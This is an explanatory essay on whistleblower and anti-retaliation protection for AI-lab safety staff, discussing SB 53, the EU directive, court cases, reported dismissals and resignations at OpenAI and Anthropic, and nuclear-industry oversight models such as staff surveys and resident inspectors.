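The EU's AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act, with the protection due to apply from 2 August 2026. The directive covers more people than SB 53, including contractors, job applicants and former employees. It also protects some disclosures to the press, for example if the authorities have failed to act on a report in time or the public is in imminent danger. But the person still has to report a breach. Signatories of the Code of Practice have promised to oversee whether risk staff get appropriate resources, so an employee could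 argue that denying the team enough compute breaks that promise. An official would then have to decide whether breaking a promise in a voluntary code counts as a breach of the Act.

The US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, would come closest to covering sidelining. It would protect people who report a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even where no other law forbids that failure. Ignoring a safety team's findings about such a danger might well qualify, though a smaller quota by itself would not. The bill would also cover contractors and former employees, and bar companies from using contracts to remove these rights. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

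### When a reassignment is retaliation

An employer can punish someone for speaking up without dismissing them. Sheila White drove a forklift at a railway yard in Tennessee. After she complained of sexual harassment, her employer moved her to laying track at the same pay. The new work was dirtier and harder, and other workers considered the forklift job more prestigious. In *Burlington Northern v. White* (2006), the US Supreme Court upheld a jury's finding that this was retaliation. The court asked whether the change might have deterred a reasonable worker from complaining. It added that a reassignment may or may not meet this test, depending on the circumstances.

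White's case was about discrimination, but a later ruling in the nuclear industry is closer to a lab's situation. Walter Tamosaitis led research for a plant that would treat radioactive waste at Hanford, in Washington State. In 2010 he raised technical safety concerns, and within days his managers removed him from the project. He kept his salary but was moved to a basement office with little to do. A federal appeals court ruled in *Tamosaitis v. URS* that a jury could decide whether his employer had violated the whistleblower law for nuclear workers by retaliating against him. The company denied retaliating and settled for $4.1 million in 2015, so no jury decided the question.

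A safety lead who writes to California's attorney general in March and is moved to a healthcare project at the same pay in April may have a strong retaliation case. Under SB 53, she has to show only that her report contributed to the decision, not that her manager wanted revenge. The lab then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have moved her anyway. The Supreme Court read a similar test the same way in *Murray v. UBS* (2024), a case about a bank analyst. The EU directive's list of banned retaliation includes demotion and transfer of duties.

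Retaliation law protects employees who speak up, so it helps little when a lab sidelines a whole team before anyone has complained, as often happens. If a lab moves an employee in February and she writes to the attorney general in March, the move can't be retaliation for the letter. Even when the complaint comes first, it is hard to prove that a lab cut a 12-person team's compute because of what one member said.

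### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni from its safety staff. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in. Korbak said OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.

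On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. They wrote that the company had been developing its policies for the investigation "in real time" and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood at the time. Balesni had worked with people outside OpenAI on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing documents, consulted his managers, and discussed the work with board members and senior executives.

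Wang, by contrast, said she had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and that the IT department failed to remove that access when she asked. She said she accidentally opened a sensitive message and told the executive within minutes. The three also denied leaking to The Information, which had published an article about Astra in September.

OpenAI said it had dismissed them for a "breach of trust" after finding that they had violated clear policies on sensitive information. According to ABC News, the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three but gave no details, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face attack.

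The letter is first-hand evidence of what the three believed they were allowed to do. It is weaker evidence of OpenAI's motive, which they had to infer, and they had obvious reasons to describe their own conduct favourably. OpenAI saw the whole investigation, but its statement is too general for anyone to check. The two accounts may also be compatible, since OpenAI could have objected to a particular document that Korbak sent to METR without objecting to his talking to METR. Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, took a similar view. According to 爱范儿, he wrote that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but that the type of information mattered a great deal.

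SB 53 probably would not have protected Korbak's or Balesni's outside contacts, even if they had revealed a catastrophic danger. METR is a private nonprofit, like many of the other groups that safety researchers talk to. The three don't describe themselves as whistleblowers. They say they were doing their ordinary work. That makes their case more worrying for colleagues whose jobs involve outsiders, who may not know what would get them dismissed. In the letter, the three asked OpenAI to set clear rules for working with outside safety organisations.

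OpenAI had faced similar disputes before. In 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team. In his public account that June, which thezvi described in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said OpenAI accused him of leaking because he had sent a planning document to outside researchers for comments. He also said he had earlier annoyed managers by warning the board about weak security. OpenAI said his warnings had not led to his dismissal. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed a safety executive after she opposed plans to allow erotica on ChatGPT. Tech Brew (2026) named her as Ryan Beiermeister. According to KFGO, OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false".

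In each of these disputes, OpenAI gave a reason that had nothing to do with dissent, and outsiders could not test it. A company that punishes critics would show this pattern, but so might one that enforces its rules strictly and employs many outspoken people. Employees can become more careful without knowing which is true. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the dismissals were already making former colleagues afraid to speak. If they are right, a drop in leaks from OpenAI will not mean that its safety teams are doing better.

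### People who resign and then speak

David Robinson left OpenAI by choice and published his reasons in The Atlantic on 3 October. He had worked there for three and a half years and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He argued that AI companies should copy nuclear power plants, which plan slowly and have several layers of backup so that one mistake can't cause a disaster. He praised his former colleagues but wrote that OpenAI was hurrying its launches and falling short of "the level of care that I believe is needed".

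OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers, improving its monitoring, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that the company shelved a launch of Astra that same week because the model had failed its own safety tests. This suggests OpenAI's safety testers could still stop a release, at least when a result was clear.

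Robinson's view deserves weight because he saw many launches up close. But he blamed the company's culture and pace, and a hurried company can neglect safety without taking anything away from its safety team. So his essay is stronger evidence that OpenAI was rushing than that it was sidelining anyone. He could probably supply the missing evidence, since he wrote 12 safety reports and should know how long the testers had each model and whether that time shrank.

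Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September, the best-known of the autumn, has even less to do with safety staff. He left with a warning that AI could become too powerful for people to control, and the speaker of the New York City Council asked him to testify the next month, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). He had worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). He warned about the technology and the race to build it, not about how Anthropic treats its safety teams.

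### Ways to ask everyone

A lab could use an anonymous survey to find out whether its staff are afraid to speak, rather than wait for one of them to take the risk. The surveyor might ask safety staff whether they had held back a concern in the past three months, whether they got the resources they asked for, and whether they would report a bad result a week before a launch. Product engineers should be asked similar questions, for comparison.

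Suppose 30 of a lab's 40 safety staff answer a survey, and 12 (40%) say they held back a concern, compared with 10% of the engineers. The ten who did not answer may be the most frightened. The true figure is 55% (22 of 40) if all ten also held back, and 30% (12 of 40) if none did. Either way, the safety staff are much more reluctant to speak than the engineers.

Staff will answer a survey honestly only if they trust whoever runs it, so an outside organisation should run it and withhold results for groups so small that a manager could guess who said what. Under the EU's Code of Practice, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that anonymous surveys show staff feel comfortable raising concerns, but the Code does not require companies to publish the answers.

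Evidence from the nuclear industry suggests that ordinary workers' survey answers contain real information about safety. Stephanie Morrow, Kenneth Koves and Valerie Barnes (2014) used a survey of workers at 63 American nuclear sites, nearly all of those operating at the time. Sites where workers described a better safety culture tended to do better on several measures of safety performance. The answers may partly have reflected workers' knowledge of how well their plant was already running, so the survey does not prove that a better culture made plants safer.

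Interviews can reveal why managers refused a request, which a survey can't. Many nuclear plants ask departing workers whether they have unreported safety concerns. At an AI lab, a board committee could interview everyone who leaves the safety function, including people who move to another team. A committee that interviewed only people leaving the company would have missed Mądry and Candela when they gave up leading Preparedness. Because the committee would interview everyone who left the function, nobody would attract attention by talking to it. However, the interviews would happen after the damage was done, and people who want a good reference or still own shares may soften their criticism. The committee could also hear the same complaint repeatedly without telling anyone outside the lab.

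A direct line to a regulator avoids that problem. The EU's AI Office has had an online tool for anonymous reports since November 2025. America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run such a system for decades and typically receives hundreds of allegations about safety or retaliation a year. The NRC tries to protect the identities of people who contact it, but it can't always do so. It can also demand records and shut a reactor, which gives operators a strong reason to answer its questions.

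At the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut, an engineer named George Galatis spent years objecting to how the plant handled spent fuel. His story reached the cover of Time in March 1996. An NRC review that year found that the plant's managers had long been intolerant of dissent. All three reactors were already shut down when the NRC ordered the owner to handle employees' concerns better and to pay for independent overseers, subject to NRC approval. The overseers interviewed workers and reported on progress in public meetings, and the first reactor did not restart until the summer of 1998. But Galatis had to go public first. The NRC had missed or tolerated the problem for years, even though it has far more power than the AI Office.

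The NRC also keeps at least two inspectors at each operating plant. They meet workers every day, so talking to one is less conspicuous than making a formal report. Labs have nothing quite like this, but evaluators who work inside a company could do a similar job. Anthropic has announced a plan to host some, and Altman promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. These evaluators will hear about refused requests and ignored objections only if safety staff feel free to talk to them, and OpenAI's safety staff have since seen the company dismiss its main technical contact with METR.
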